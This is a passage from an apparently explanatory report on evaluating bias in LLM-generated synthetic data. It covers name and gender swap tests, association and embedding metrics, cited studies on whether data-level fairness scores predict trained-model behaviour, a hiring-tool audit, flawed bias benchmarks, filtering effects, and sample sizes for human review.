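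Suppose the team runs the test on its 400 female applicants, and 28 of them change from "reject" to "hire" when presented as men, while 8 change from "hire" to "reject". The flip score is 36 out of 400, or 9%, and the net advantage of being a man is 20 out of 400, or 5%. The flip score measures how often the label changes when the gender does, and the net advantage measures how much those changes favor men. Some of the flips may be noise, since many models give different answers to the same prompt. The team can measure this noise by resubmitting unchanged profiles and counting how many labels flip.

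Swapping gender is also difficult. "Her" becomes "him" in some sentences and "his" in others. A profile may mention a women's college or a year of maternity leave, which may not fit after the swap, and in Spanish or Arabic the adjectives and verbs may have to change as well. A careless swap produces strange text, and the model's output may change because of that rather than because of the gender.

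The test's main limitation is that it only finds bias in how a model reacts to a finished profile. If the generator wrote weaker careers for women, changing "Maria" to "Mark" leaves the weak career in place, and Mark gets the same rejection. The flip score could therefore be zero in a dataset with a 15-point gap in hiring rates. To find that sort of bias, the team has to swap the name in the prompt, generate many profiles for each version and compare the two sets.

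### Word associations

Hiring labels are easy to count, but much of the bias in text lies in the descriptions. The simplest measure compares how often a word w appears in each group's profiles:

association(w) = log₂ [ P(w | woman) / P(w | man) ]

If "warm" appears in 90 of the 400 women's profiles (22.5%) and 45 of the 600 men's (7.5%), it is three times as common for women, and its score is 1.6. A word that is equally common for women and men has a score of 0. The team should compare people in the same job where it can, because a difference across the whole dataset may only mean that the generator assigned nursing jobs to women more often than to men.

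The team can check the dataset for a list of suspect words or score every word in it. A list misses any stereotype that its makers didn't think of. Scoring every word can catch those stereotypes but also produces false alarms. Among 5,000 words with no real association, about 250 would pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance. Neither approach accounts for context, so "she was never warm" counts the same as "she was warm".

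Embedding measures can pick up associations between words that rarely appear together. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists of numbers as their embeddings. The score for a word such as "engineer" is

s(w) = average similarity of w to female words − average similarity of w to male words

where the female words might be "she", "woman" and "daughter". The Word Embedding Association Test applies this to two sets of words, for example about careers and about family, and divides the difference between their average scores by the standard deviation. The result depends on where the embeddings come from. If the team uses a ready-made embedding model, it may mostly measure stereotypes that the model learned elsewhere. Training embeddings on the generated text avoids this, but needs far more than 1,000 profiles.

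None of these measures would detect that every nurse in our earlier dataset felt a calling in childhood, but diversity metrics might. Zhang and colleagues list some of these, including the ratio of distinct words to total words and the average similarity between texts. Although they are not fairness metrics by themselves, a team can compute them separately for each group to see whether, say, the male nurses all have the same life story.

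### Who belongs to which group?

Every metric described so far, except swap tests and some embedding measures, requires the team to know which people in the dataset are men and which are women. Biographies have no separate field for this information.

Generated data has an advantage here, because the pipeline can save the sex, name or persona in each prompt. It still has to check that the generator did as it was told. Without such records, the team can use several kinds of clues, all of them unreliable in some cases:

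- **Pronouns and words like "mother".** These work well in short English biographies written in the third person. They fail in first-person text, and in languages such as Persian and Turkish, which use one pronoun for "he" and "she". A simple count also goes wrong when a woman's biography is mostly about her male boss.
- **Names.** Andrea is usually a man in Italy and a woman in the United States. Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet often lose the characters that would have hinted at a person's sex. Surnames are a weak guide to race, since many Black and white Americans share the same ones.
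- **A classifier or language model.** It can combine many clues, but one of them may be the stereotype under investigation. If it takes a "warm" nurse for a woman because she is warm, the team will find that warmth goes with women.

Even random mistakes make the groups look more alike, because they mix the groups together. Suppose the team assigns the wrong sex to 20% of our applicants, regardless of their labels. The measured hiring rates become 47.9% for men and 39.1% for women. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 9, and the ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.82, so a dataset that failed the four-fifths test now passes.

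Many texts will contain no usable clue to the person's group. If the team leaves these texts out, its results cover only the rest, and it should report how many texts remain. Some characteristics, such as disability or sexual orientation, are mentioned so rarely that comparing groups may be impossible, and the people whose biographies do mention them are unlikely to be typical. Labeling the groups by hand is more accurate for some of these cases but costs more.

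### Training a student to test the data

The most direct audit applies the same metrics to a trained student's decisions about real people, as Recasens and colleagues did. Researchers call this "train on synthetic, test on real". It needs more than any other check:

| Metric | Group labels | Correct answers | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation count | Yes | No | No |
| Parity difference or ratio | Yes | No | No |
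| Equalised odds | Yes | Yes | No |
| Name or pronoun swap | Something to swap | No | Labelling model or student |
| Word association | Yes | No | No |
| Embedding association | Lists of gendered words | No | Embedding model |
| Train on synthetic, test on real | Yes, for real people | Yes, for error rates | Trained student |

Voria and colleagues went only part of the way. Besides German Credit, they had GPT-4o imitate a dataset of heart patients and one of school students. Their prompts described each column and included zero, one or two real examples, which gave 27 generated datasets in all. They trained 27 kinds of conventional classifier on each dataset and measured parity, equal opportunity and average odds for groups defined by age and sex together. They tested some students' accuracy on real data but measured fairness only on the same kind of data that the classifiers had trained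 on. A positive gap in this table favours the group that they consider privileged:

| Training data | Accuracy on the same kind of data | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit, real | 72.5% | 8.3 |
| Generated, no examples | 90.8% | 17.3 |
| Generated, one example | 83.8% | 5.5 |
| Generated, two examples | 92.4% | −44.1 |
| Heart Disease, real | 87.8% | −1.6 |
| Generated, no examples | 49.8% | −2.6 |
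| Generated, one example | 49.9% | −0.4 |
| Generated, two examples | 50.2% | −3.8 |
| Student Performance, real | 83.9% | 18.6 |
| Generated, no examples | 72.2% | −0.6 |
| Generated, one example | 51.8% | −3.1 |
| Generated, two examples | 51.3% | −4.4 |

Voria and colleagues conclude that prompts with one example make the classifiers fairer on most metrics without reducing performance too much. But the classifiers may look fairer because they were often guessing, and a classifier that guesses tends to treat all groups alike. On the generated heart data and most of the generated student data, they were right only about half the time, probably because they found almost nothing to learn. The student data generated without examples is more encouraging, because the gap nearly disappeared while accuracy stayed at 72%.

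The large gap with two German Credit examples should also be read with caution. In one of the three datasets behind that figure, the applicants' average age was 117 and the oldest was 460. Voria and colleagues describe applicants above the mean age as privileged, so a few impossible ages can change who belongs to which group. The software still computed a parity gap, although anyone who scrolled through the file would have seen the problem.

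In *FairTabGen*, Nagesh, Shakibhamedan and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers on real patients from MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records. The classifiers predicted whether a patient would stay longer than four days. Their method gives GPT-4o 200 real records and asks for new ones that are realistic, diverse and causally fair with respect to race. They trained a classifier on the generated records and compared its AUROC and flip score with those of classifiers trained on the real records and on the output of two earlier generators, DECAF and CLLM. AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks patients, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The flip score is the average change in the prediction when only the race column changes.

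| Training data | AUROC | Flip score | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.851 | 0.042 | 0.065 |
| DECAF | 0.816 | 0.097 | 0.012 |
| CLLM | 0.639 | 0.081 | 0.024 |
| FairTabGen | 0.644 | 0.025 | 0.001 |

FairTabGen has the best score on both fairness metrics, but its classifier is far worse at predicting long stays than the one trained on real records. Weak prediction can't fully explain the small gaps, since CLLM's classifier is just as weak and has larger gaps. The share of Black patients also rose, from 18% of the real records to 49% of the generated ones. Fairness metrics can give conflicting results for the same dataset. DECAF removed most of the parity gap and kept most of the accuracy, but more than doubled the flip score.

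The choice of classifier mattered about as much as the choice of data. All four rows used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. When Nagesh and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the real records instead, it had a flip score of 0.00, a parity gap of 0.02 and an AUROC of 0.78. A hospital that wanted a fair and useful predictor would have done better with this model than with the generated data. Because a downstream score depends on both the dataset and the student, a team that switches to another student has to measure again.

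A small overall gap can also hide larger ones that cancel out. Nagesh, Wang and Rahmani (2025), in *FairCauseSyn*, split the difference in death rates between male and female heart-failure patients into three parts: a direct effect of sex, an indirect effect through clinical measurements such as blood pressure, and a spurious effect that comes from age. The split depends on an assumed diagram of what causes what. In their formula,

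total gap = direct effect − indirect effect − spurious effect

For the 299 real patients, the total gap was −1.2 points, but the direct and indirect effects were −4.8 and −4.7 points and almost cancelled. In the generated data, the direct effect was still −4.3 points but the indirect effect almost disappeared, so the total gap grew to −4.9 points. The totals had standard deviations above 5 points, which is too noisy to prove that the overall gap changed. The loss of the indirect effect is much clearer, because its standard deviation was only 0.7 points. GPT-style generators can evidently reproduce one route by which sex is linked to an outcome and drop another, and a parity check alone would not show which was lost.

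## Does a good fairness score mean the trained model will be fair?

A good fairness score does not reliably mean the trained model will be fair. Experiments by Recasens and colleagues and by Li and colleagues showed that a student model can turn out more or less fair than its training data suggests.

Few researchers have compared data-level and downstream metrics on generated text. Most of the evidence comes from an older dispute about whether stereotypes inside a language model predict how it behaves in use.

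### Three metrics on the same generated text

Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues made a direct comparison in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*. They started with 50 short instructions, such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse", and had Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, write five new instructions from each. The output then served as seeds for the next generation, so the 50 instructions grew to 250, then 1,250 and finally 6,250. They did this with low-bias, medium-bias and high-bias seeds, and tried four strategies:

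- Unmodified generation.
- Gender-swapped pairs, in which every gendered instruction gets a counterpart for the other sex, so that male nurses and female engineers appear too.
- Filtering, in which a rule discards strongly stereotyped instructions.
- Size matching, which adds neutral instructions until the dataset is as large as the one with swapped pairs. This shows whether size alone makes a difference.

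They also used three metrics. The rule-based metric is the share of gendered instructions that pair an occupation with the stereotypical pronoun, such as "nurse" with "she". The embedding metric is the share of instructions whose embeddings are much closer to the typical male seed than to the typical female one, or the reverse. For the downstream metric, they trained a simple classifier to predict from an instruction's embedding whether it was male- or female-associated, and took the difference between the two probabilities.

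The two data-level metrics could move in opposite directions. With medium-bias seeds and unmodified generation, the embedding score fell from 0.180 to 0.134 over three generations, while the rule-based score rose from 0.467 to 0.579. A team that computed only one metric would have concluded that bias was either falling or rising, depending on which it chose. Kattamuri and colleagues think the embedding score converges on a level of about 0.11 to 0.13 that is built into the model. The embedding scores from different runs did move closer together, but the high-bias run was still at 0.203 when the experiment ended.

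These are the downstream scores, where lower is better:

| Seeds | Unmodified | Gender-swapped pairs | Filtered | Size-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low bias | 0.424 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.424 |
| Medium bias | 0.140 | 0.009 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| High bias | 0.057 | 0.039 | 0.057 | 0.108 |
| Average | 0.207 | 0.018 | 0.192 | 0.219 |

Gender-swapped pairs cut the average from 0.207 to 0.018, even though they had the highest embedding bias of the four strategies. Kattamuri and colleagues explain that swapping produces one male and one female cluster of text, far apart but equal in size. The embedding metric counts the distance as bias, while the downstream score depends more on the balance.

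Filtering was much less dependable. It removed the instructions that scored as stereotyped, but with medium-bias seeds the downstream score nearly doubled, from 0.140 to 0.278. Kattamuri and colleagues suspect that the filter also removed useful examples and made the data less varied.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. It comes from a single model with about 2 billion parameters, and the differences in embedding bias between strategies were not statistically significant (p = 0.80 for swapped pairs against unmodified generation), so the higher embedding bias of the swapped pairs could be noise. The average fell by 91%, but the reduction with high-bias seeds was only 32%.

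The downstream test is the biggest weakness, because the classifier does no real task and makes no decisions about real people. Swapping may also have lowered the test's score almost automatically, since a classifier has little reason to predict one sex more often if every gendered instruction has a counterpart for the other sex. The unmodified data supports this reading, because its downstream score was highest with the least biased seeds and lowest with the most biased ones. That pattern is odd for a measure of stereotyping but makes sense if the score mostly reflects uneven numbers of male and female instructions.

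Gender-swapping did much less in a harder test. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained three language models to predict income, employment or credit risk from records of real people, with and without a gender-swapped copy of each training record. Without the copies, the parity gaps between men and women ranged from about 5 to 34 percentage points. Adding the copies changed the gap by two points or less in eight of nine comparisons, and in one of those eight the gap grew. The study used real records, not generated ones, but it did measure the behavior of trained models.

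### An older dispute about language models

Researchers distinguish between intrinsic bias, meaning stereotyped associations inside a model, and application bias, meaning unequal results when the model is used for a task. Intrinsic metrics measure a model rather than its training data, but as with data-level metrics, the question is whether an easy early measurement can replace a later test.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). They trained word embeddings in English and Spanish and used them in systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to and systems that detect hate speech. They then deliberately raised or lowered the bias in the embeddings and measured bias again in both the embeddings and the systems, across hundreds of models.

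WEAT was not a good predictor, because in most cases the two kinds of bias had no correlation or a negative one. They had a moderate positive correlation in a few cases, such as the pronoun task with word2vec, one of the two methods used to make embeddings.

One way the researchers changed the bias was to remove up to 5% of the training text, choosing sentences that fitted or contradicted stereotypes. Our team might do something similar with its generated biographies. On English hate speech, these removals produced a moderate negative correlation between WEAT and the gap between men and women in recall, the share of hateful posts that the system catches. A team that edited its data until the WEAT score improved could therefore have widened that gap.

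The same data can produce opposite biases. Before making any changes, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained embeddings on the same English tweets with word2vec and with fastText. The share of flagged posts that were actually hateful was 10 points higher for posts aimed at men than for posts aimed at women with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec. A metric computed only from the dataset gives those tweets one score, so it couldn't have predicted both results.

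Later studies found that the choice of metric explains part of the disagreement. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared intrinsic metrics with application metrics on 19 language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. For toxicity and sentiment, the correlations between the two types ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and few were significantly positive. But some of the metrics measured different harms. One intrinsic metric compared how closely a model associated groups with pleasant and unpleasant words, while several application metrics measured toxicity.

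When Cao and colleagues switched to toxic and non-toxic words, that metric's correlation with gender differences in the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. Most of its other correlations with toxicity measures also rose, but many were still too weak to distinguish from chance.

In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) used the same kind of task as our team, predicting professions from real biographies. Some intrinsic metrics tracked the bias of their five trained models well, and others tracked it poorly. Many of these metrics insert a word such as "woman" into a supposedly neutral sentence, and even tiny changes to that sentence's wording affected the scores. Scores from "There is the ..." and "The ... is there", for example, were slightly negatively correlated. Delobelle and colleagues recommend combining a few of the better intrinsic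 metrics with tests on the actual task.

### Retests on newer models

The models in those studies are now old, and results from newer ones are still mixed. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared seven chat models' results on three short bias tests with their results on three realistic writing tasks: bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English. The model that looked least biased on the short tests was also least biased on the writing tasks only as often as chance would predict. Results on the writing tasks also correlated poorly with each other, so a team that tests its student model on one task can't assume the result holds for another.

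*Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar comparison in a Nepali cultural context. It found that a model's agreement with a stereotype poorly predicted bias in the text it generated about the same stereotype, and that the correlation was often negative.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight recent models with Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite family. In one test, each model guessed what sort of school or university a person with a given surname had attended. In another, it scored applications for academic places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid. The applications were identical except for the name.

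Gemini 3.6 Flash put the probability of a high-status education 62 percentage points higher for elite surnames than for common ones, but its application scores were practically the same for both. Llama 4 Maverick's gap on the education test was only 7 points, yet it was the only model whose application scores favored elite names by a nominally significant amount, and that amount was tiny. Across the eight models, the correlation between the two tests was 0.20.

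That figure is very imprecise because it comes from only eight models, and the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The applications also listed clear evidence of merit, so surnames had little chance to affect the decision. Since almost no model favoured elite names, there was hardly any difference in behaviour for the first test to predict. The result shows that a strong stereotype need not affect a decision, but it can't rule out a link in tasks with weaker evidence of merit.

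In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that earlier studies often missed the link between a model's bias before and after prompting because they used different metrics for each. They measured both by how much more often a model matched each of 40 occupations with "he" than with "she", first using its word probabilities and then its replies to a multiple-choice prompt. The correlation between the two was at least 0.94 in all four models. On a separate set of questions, it was at least 0.98 for age but only at least 0.42 for nationality.

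These correlations mostly compare occupations within one model. They show that the jobs a model associates with men are the same before and after prompting. The size of the bias can still change. In Llama 3 70B, a simple prompt reduced the average bias from 22% to 10%. The models also received no further training, whereas a student model's behaviour changes because of training.

The results of Sivakumar and Abdullah X are therefore compatible. An early measurement predicts later behaviour well when both involve nearly the same task, but much less well when one involves a stereotype and the other a decision. The rise from 0.21 to 0.91 in Cao and colleagues' results also fits this pattern.

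Arzaghi and colleagues tested whether reducing a stereotype would make decisions fairer, which correlations can't show. They trained models to give "men" and "women" similar probabilities in answer to questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" They then trained these models on the income, employment and credit tasks. The gap between men and women shrank in 23 of 27 comparisons, which is good evidence of some causal link.

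But the effect was often small. In Llama-3.1, the difference between the probabilities of the stereotypical answer and its opposite fell from 0.56 to 0.06, but the parity gap in income predictions fell only from 30.8 to 30.3 points. On the credit task, the same model's equalised-odds gap rose from 0.13 to 0.24. A team that relied on the difference in probabilities would have expected a far bigger improvement and missed that the gap on the credit task had widened.

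### Fair by sex and by race, but not by both

A metric can also mislead when the team compares the wrong groups. Suppose the generator writes a new batch of 1,000 job applicants with these "hire" labels:

| | White | Black | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 126 of 360 (35%) | 144 of 240 (60%) | 270 of 600 (45%) |
| Women | 144 of 240 (60%) | 36 of 160 (22.5%) | 180 of 400 (45%) |
| Total | 270 of 600 (45%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) |

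The parity gap is zero for both sex and race, but Black women get a "hire" label less than half as often as white women or Black men do. Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu (2018) call this problem fairness gerrymandering.

Checking more combinations of traits helps, but the groups become too small. Two sexes, five racial groups, four age bands and disability status make 80 combinations, or about 12 applicants each in a dataset of 1,000. A hiring rate near 50% in a group that size has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. With so many comparisons, some large gaps will also appear by chance.

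Our team can generate more profiles for the small groups, which is harder with real data. This makes the count more precise, but the new profiles still reflect how the generator portrays, say, an older disabled Black woman. They can show how the generator treats such people in the profiles, but not how the student model will treat real people.

### A hiring tool that passed its audit

Pooling different jobs can hide bias in the same way. The best example comes from hiring tools that employers actually used. These tools learned from real people's data, so the example is only indirect evidence about synthetic data. Their vendor, pymetrics, recommended or rejected applicants based on their results in online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

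| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Ratio to highest rate | Positions showing adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the positions, every group passed the four-fifths test. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier found the same thing using the same method. But US guidelines apply the test to each job separately. For the last column, Bommasani and colleagues counted the positions where a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. Without that correction, 17.6% of positions would have shown adverse impact on Black applicants.

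An auditor who averages a hiring tool's results across positions can miss bias in some of them. About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to the 10.6% of positions with adverse impact. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, illustrates the averaging problem with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

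The vendor had tried to remove bias from each model before use. Outside researchers whom it funded inspected seven models, a small number compared with the 555 in the data, and confirmed that the vendor had constrained those seven to avoid adverse impact during training. The tool as a whole still showed adverse impact on real applicants. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

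Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of which applicants were qualified, so they could not calculate error rates. Adverse impact alone also does not prove that an employer broke the law. More than 60% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups. The researchers expect that this led them to underestimate the problem, partly because they had to leave out positions with fewer than 30 applicants of known race.

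Our team could make the same mistake with its biographies. If the generator favours men in engineering and women in nursing, the pooled figures may look balanced even though both professions are skewed. The team should calculate its metrics separately for each profession, and for each prompt if it uses several.

### Flawed tests

Sometimes the metric is fine but the test material is faulty. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks, consist of sentence pairs in which one sentence fits a stereotype and the other doesn't. The bias score depends on how often a model prefers the stereotypical sentence. Delobelle and colleagues report that Blodgett and colleagues (2021) found ambiguities, unstated assumptions and poor-quality data in these benchmarks.

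A pair can mislead when its sentences differ in more than sex, as in "She stayed at home with the baby" and "He stayed at home with a beer". A model may prefer the first because "baby" is a more likely word there than "beer", a reason unrelated to sex. Delobelle and colleagues found that CrowS-Pairs tracked bias in the biography task less well than some other metrics, and they think its flaws may explain this.

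Translating a bias test can create new faults. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that the Spanish version of WEAT included English names such as Amy, which are uncommon in Spanish and suggest a higher social class. Most of its nouns for both science and art, such as *ciencia* and *escultura*, were grammatically feminine. Embeddings of words with the same grammatical gender tend to be similar, so the test partly measured grammar. The researchers had to rewrite much of the test.

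Fairness scores may not be comparable even when the test questions are sound. Several research groups use BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, but calculate its bias score with different formulas. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an apparent difference between two models may come from the different formulas.

Downstream tests are sensitive to such choices too. Cao and colleagues had GPT-2 continue five prompts 100 times each and used a classifier to find negative sentences. When they raised the temperature from 0.5 to 1.0, which makes output more random, the share of negative sentences rose from 4.6% to 15.6%. A team that compares two student models has to use the same settings for both, or it may mistake the effect of temperature for a difference in bias.

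### Filters that improve the score by removing people

A dataset can also get a better score because a filter has removed text by or about the people it was supposed to protect. Dodge and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a large corpus of web text whose makers discarded every page containing a word on a banned list. This filter removed text in African American English much more often than text in white-aligned English, and it removed harmless pages that mentioned gay and lesbian people.

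Automatic toxicity detectors had a similar fault. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues cite two 2019 studies in which hate-speech detectors were biased against African American English, and they warn that such errors can censor a group's writing. If a team filters data with one of these detectors and then measures toxicity with the same detector, the score is bound to improve, however much harmless text the filter discarded.

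Filtering toxic text out of training data can make the trained model less fair. Xu and colleagues (2021) compared several ways to make language models less toxic, including further training on filtered text. The models produced less toxic output but became worse at handling African American English and text that mentioned minority groups. Those models are older, but in recent tests by Stranisci and Hardmeier and by Deas and colleagues, filters still removed some groups' text more often than others'. To catch the problem, a team can count each group's texts before and after filtering and read some of what the filter discarded.

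### What the scores are good for

Fairness metrics are still useful, especially for tracking a bias that the team has already identified and can define. If 15 of our 500 generated nurses are men and the team wants 60, a count will show whether a new prompt has worked. The number of male nurses is itself what the team wants to change, so the count is useful even if it doesn't predict anything about the student. Similarly, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise against using WEAT to measure bias in models but still consider it a good way to describe bias in human texts.

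If the team wants to predict the student's behaviour, it should choose a metric as close as possible to the student's task, as Cao and colleagues recommend. For a student that will identify professions, the accuracy of the labels on men's and women's biographies is probably a better guide than the similarity of "nurse" and "she" in an embedding.

The team can also test the link by making several versions of the dataset with different scores, training a small student model on each, and checking whether the students' biases change with the scores. This takes more than a few runs, because a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 with five students, or about 0.7 with eight, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The result may not hold for a different generator or a larger student.

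It helps to keep one metric out of the filtering so that it can serve as a more independent check. Kattamuri and colleagues used the rule-based score to decide which instructions to discard, so a low rule-based score afterwards would have proved little.

Scores can also help people decide what to read first. *BiasTrace* (2026) scored the reasoning that the open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote about 500 cases from the COMPAS data for signs of bias. The correlation between a case's score and its contribution to unfairness between racial groups was only 0.38, but the 20% of cases that scored highest included 62% of the 20% that contributed most. Picking cases at random would have found about 20% of them. A simpler rating from 0 to 5 did better at finding the worst 5%, so a team with time to read only a few examples might prefer it.

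## How is human review done, and how much of a dataset does it reach?

In human review, a few people usually read a small sample of the generated data, often less than 1%, and judge each example on its own. Some teams read every example, mainly when the dataset is small. Reviewers who read only a sample quickly find common faults but can easily miss rare ones. Reading examples one by one also makes it hard to notice a skew across the whole dataset, such as a shortage of male nurses, unless reviewers keep count.

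### Spot checks

Kapania and colleagues conducted interviews between May and August 2024, and most of the checking they heard about was informal spot-checking. One interviewee looked at examples every few weeks and often found that the generator hadn't followed the prompt. Interviewees acknowledged that staying consistent was hard, especially when different team members read the examples.

A spot check is enough to find a glaring fault. One interviewee noticed, just by reading the output, that it mentioned tacos far too often. Any handful of examples would have revealed the problem, but nobody would have thought to compute a metric for it.

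Subtler faults are harder to spot because the reviewer has to know what good data looks like, and the interviewees had no agreed answer. They wanted diverse, natural data. One measured diversity mainly by counting non-duplicate outputs, but biographies can differ in wording and still tell the same story. Another had no clear way to tell whether the data portrayed under-represented groups accurately. Deadlines made this worse because companies put generating more data ahead of checking it. One interviewee said that "people just don't want to do [the validation] right now".

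### Random samples with a stopping rule

A more disciplined team draws its sample at random and decides in advance which result will make it reject the data. Manufacturers have long accepted or refused batches of goods in this way. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, applied the method to labelled datasets. One of their plans is for a batch of 1,000 items, which happens to be the number of biographies our team generated:

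1. Read 144 items.
2. Accept the batch if at most 3 are faulty, and reject it if more than 9 are.
3. Otherwise, read another 144 and accept the batch only if the two samples together contain at most 9 faulty items.

This plan accepts the batch at least 95% of the time if 2% of the items are faulty, and at most 20% of the time if 5% are faulty.

Reviewers can save more time by deciding after each item whether they have seen enough. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues simulated this on two datasets with known error rates. For film reviews with 2% wrong labels, the reviewer had to read about 155 items on average, compared with 305 for a single sample of fixed size. For news sentences with 6.4% errors, the figures were 98 and 278. The same mathematics applies to synthetic data, although neither of these datasets was synthetic. Rejecting a batch is easier when a model wrote it, because the team can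 correct the prompt and generate another.

A team can use such a plan to decide whether to accept a batch, but estimating the fault rate precisely requires reading more items. With a sample of 100 items and a true rate of 5%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way.

### Reviewing every example

Yuan, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2021), in *SynthBio*, used human review to create biographies of fictional people much like our team's, but for testing models. A language model invented lists of facts about each person, and six raters corrected them. The model then wrote biographies from the corrected lists, and one of 11 raters reviewed each biography. The raters deleted claims that the facts did not support, added missing facts and fixed clumsy language. They discarded 43% of the 8,304 biographies as beyond saving and edited 97% of the rest.

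Editing can introduce new problems. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) built *WANLI* by having a model write pairs of sentences for training other models to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In pilots, reviewers who rewrote the pairs freely often brought back the repetitive patterns that had spoiled earlier, human-written datasets. Liu and colleagues therefore asked for minimal changes, and reviewers revised only 3.5% of the pairs they kept.

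### Votes and experts

When several people read the same example, the team needs a rule for combining their answers. Two crowdworkers reviewed each of the 118,724 sentence pairs for WANLI. Liu and colleagues dropped a pair if either worker rejected it, but kept an edit only if both workers had made one. If the workers chose different labels, the researchers picked one of the two at random.

*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset of hateful and harmless statements about 13 minority groups, written by a model for training hate-speech detectors. Three crowdworkers judged whether each reviewed statement was toxic, harmless or ambiguous. All three agreed in 55% of cases, and at least two agreed in 93%.

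The number of flags required to discard a biography makes a large difference. Suppose three people read our team's biographies, and each independently flags 60% of the stereotyped ones. All three will flag 22% of them, at least two will flag 65%, and at least one will flag 94%. Acting on a single flag catches the most stereotypes but also discards the largest number of harmless biographies. Extra readers help less if they all tend to miss the same stereotypes.

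Some faults are visible only to people with special knowledge, such as doctors, native speakers or members of the group the text describes. Members of an expert panel can judge examples separately, then discuss the ones they disagree on. Published expert reviews are often very small. For *StethoLM* (2026), a model that analyses heart and lung sounds, one researcher with clinical training read 70 generated question-and-answer pairs, ten for each type of task. For *HumanLLM* (2026), three graduate students scored 120 training examples for plausibility and invented content, with two students reading each example.

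### Reviewing the inputs and the first batch

A mistake in a seed example can recur in thousands of generated examples, so it often makes sense to read the seeds first. Hartvigsen and colleagues collected 20 to 50 example sentences for each type of prompt, partly by picking good ones from the model's own output. With 26 types of prompt, that makes at most 1,300 sentences, from which the model produced 274,186 statements.

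*SCoRE* (2025), a test of common-sense reasoning, took a similar approach. Eight graduate students read every entry in the knowledge base behind the questions and revised about 15%. Ten students then read 10% of the generated questions, and the team repeated this check after making corrections. The last round exposed a faulty program that was causing errors in one subject area. Fixing it also let the team correct questions that nobody had read.

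Reviewers can also read a pilot batch before the main run. For *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a set of conversations for training safer models, three annotators judged whether 100 pilot conversations were plausible. The developers refined their rules, and annotators judged another 100 before large-scale generation began. The share of conversations on which all three annotators agreed rose from 81% to 89%. (This measures agreement, so it is not the same as the share that were plausible.)

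If our team checked the seeds, it would find that nine of the ten nurses are women, but it would still have to read some of the output to find the associations that the generator adds.

### What can a small sample miss?

If a fault affects a share p of the examples, the chance that a random sample of n examples contains at least one faulty example is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of examples with the fault | 50 read | 200 read | 1,000 read |
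|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 39% | 87% | over 99% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |

Dataset size hardly affects these figures, as long as the dataset is much larger than the sample. A sample of 200 is about as likely to include an example with a 0.5% fault in a dataset of 50 million examples as in one of 50,000. Size matters much more for removing every faulty example. In the dataset of 50,000, a 0.5% fault affects 250 examples, and a sample of 200 contains only one of them on average.

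If the reviewer again flags only 60% of the faulty examples they read, the chance of flagging at least one in a sample of 200 falls from 63% to 45%.

If a reviewer finds no faulty examples among n, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is about 5%. A team that reads 300 examples without finding a fault can therefore say only that the rate is probably below 1%. In a dataset of 50,000, that could still mean up to 500 faulty examples. To lower the limit to 50, the team would have to read 3,000 examples and find no faults.

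All of this assumes a random sample. A reviewer who starts at the top of the file may read 50 variations on the same seed.

A random sample will also contain few members of small groups. Suppose 750 of 50,000 biographies are about male nurses, and 150 of those contain a stereotype about men in nursing. That is 0.3% of the dataset, so a random sample of 200 would have a 55% chance of including none of them. If the team instead drew its 200 biographies only from those about male nurses, about 40 would contain the stereotype.

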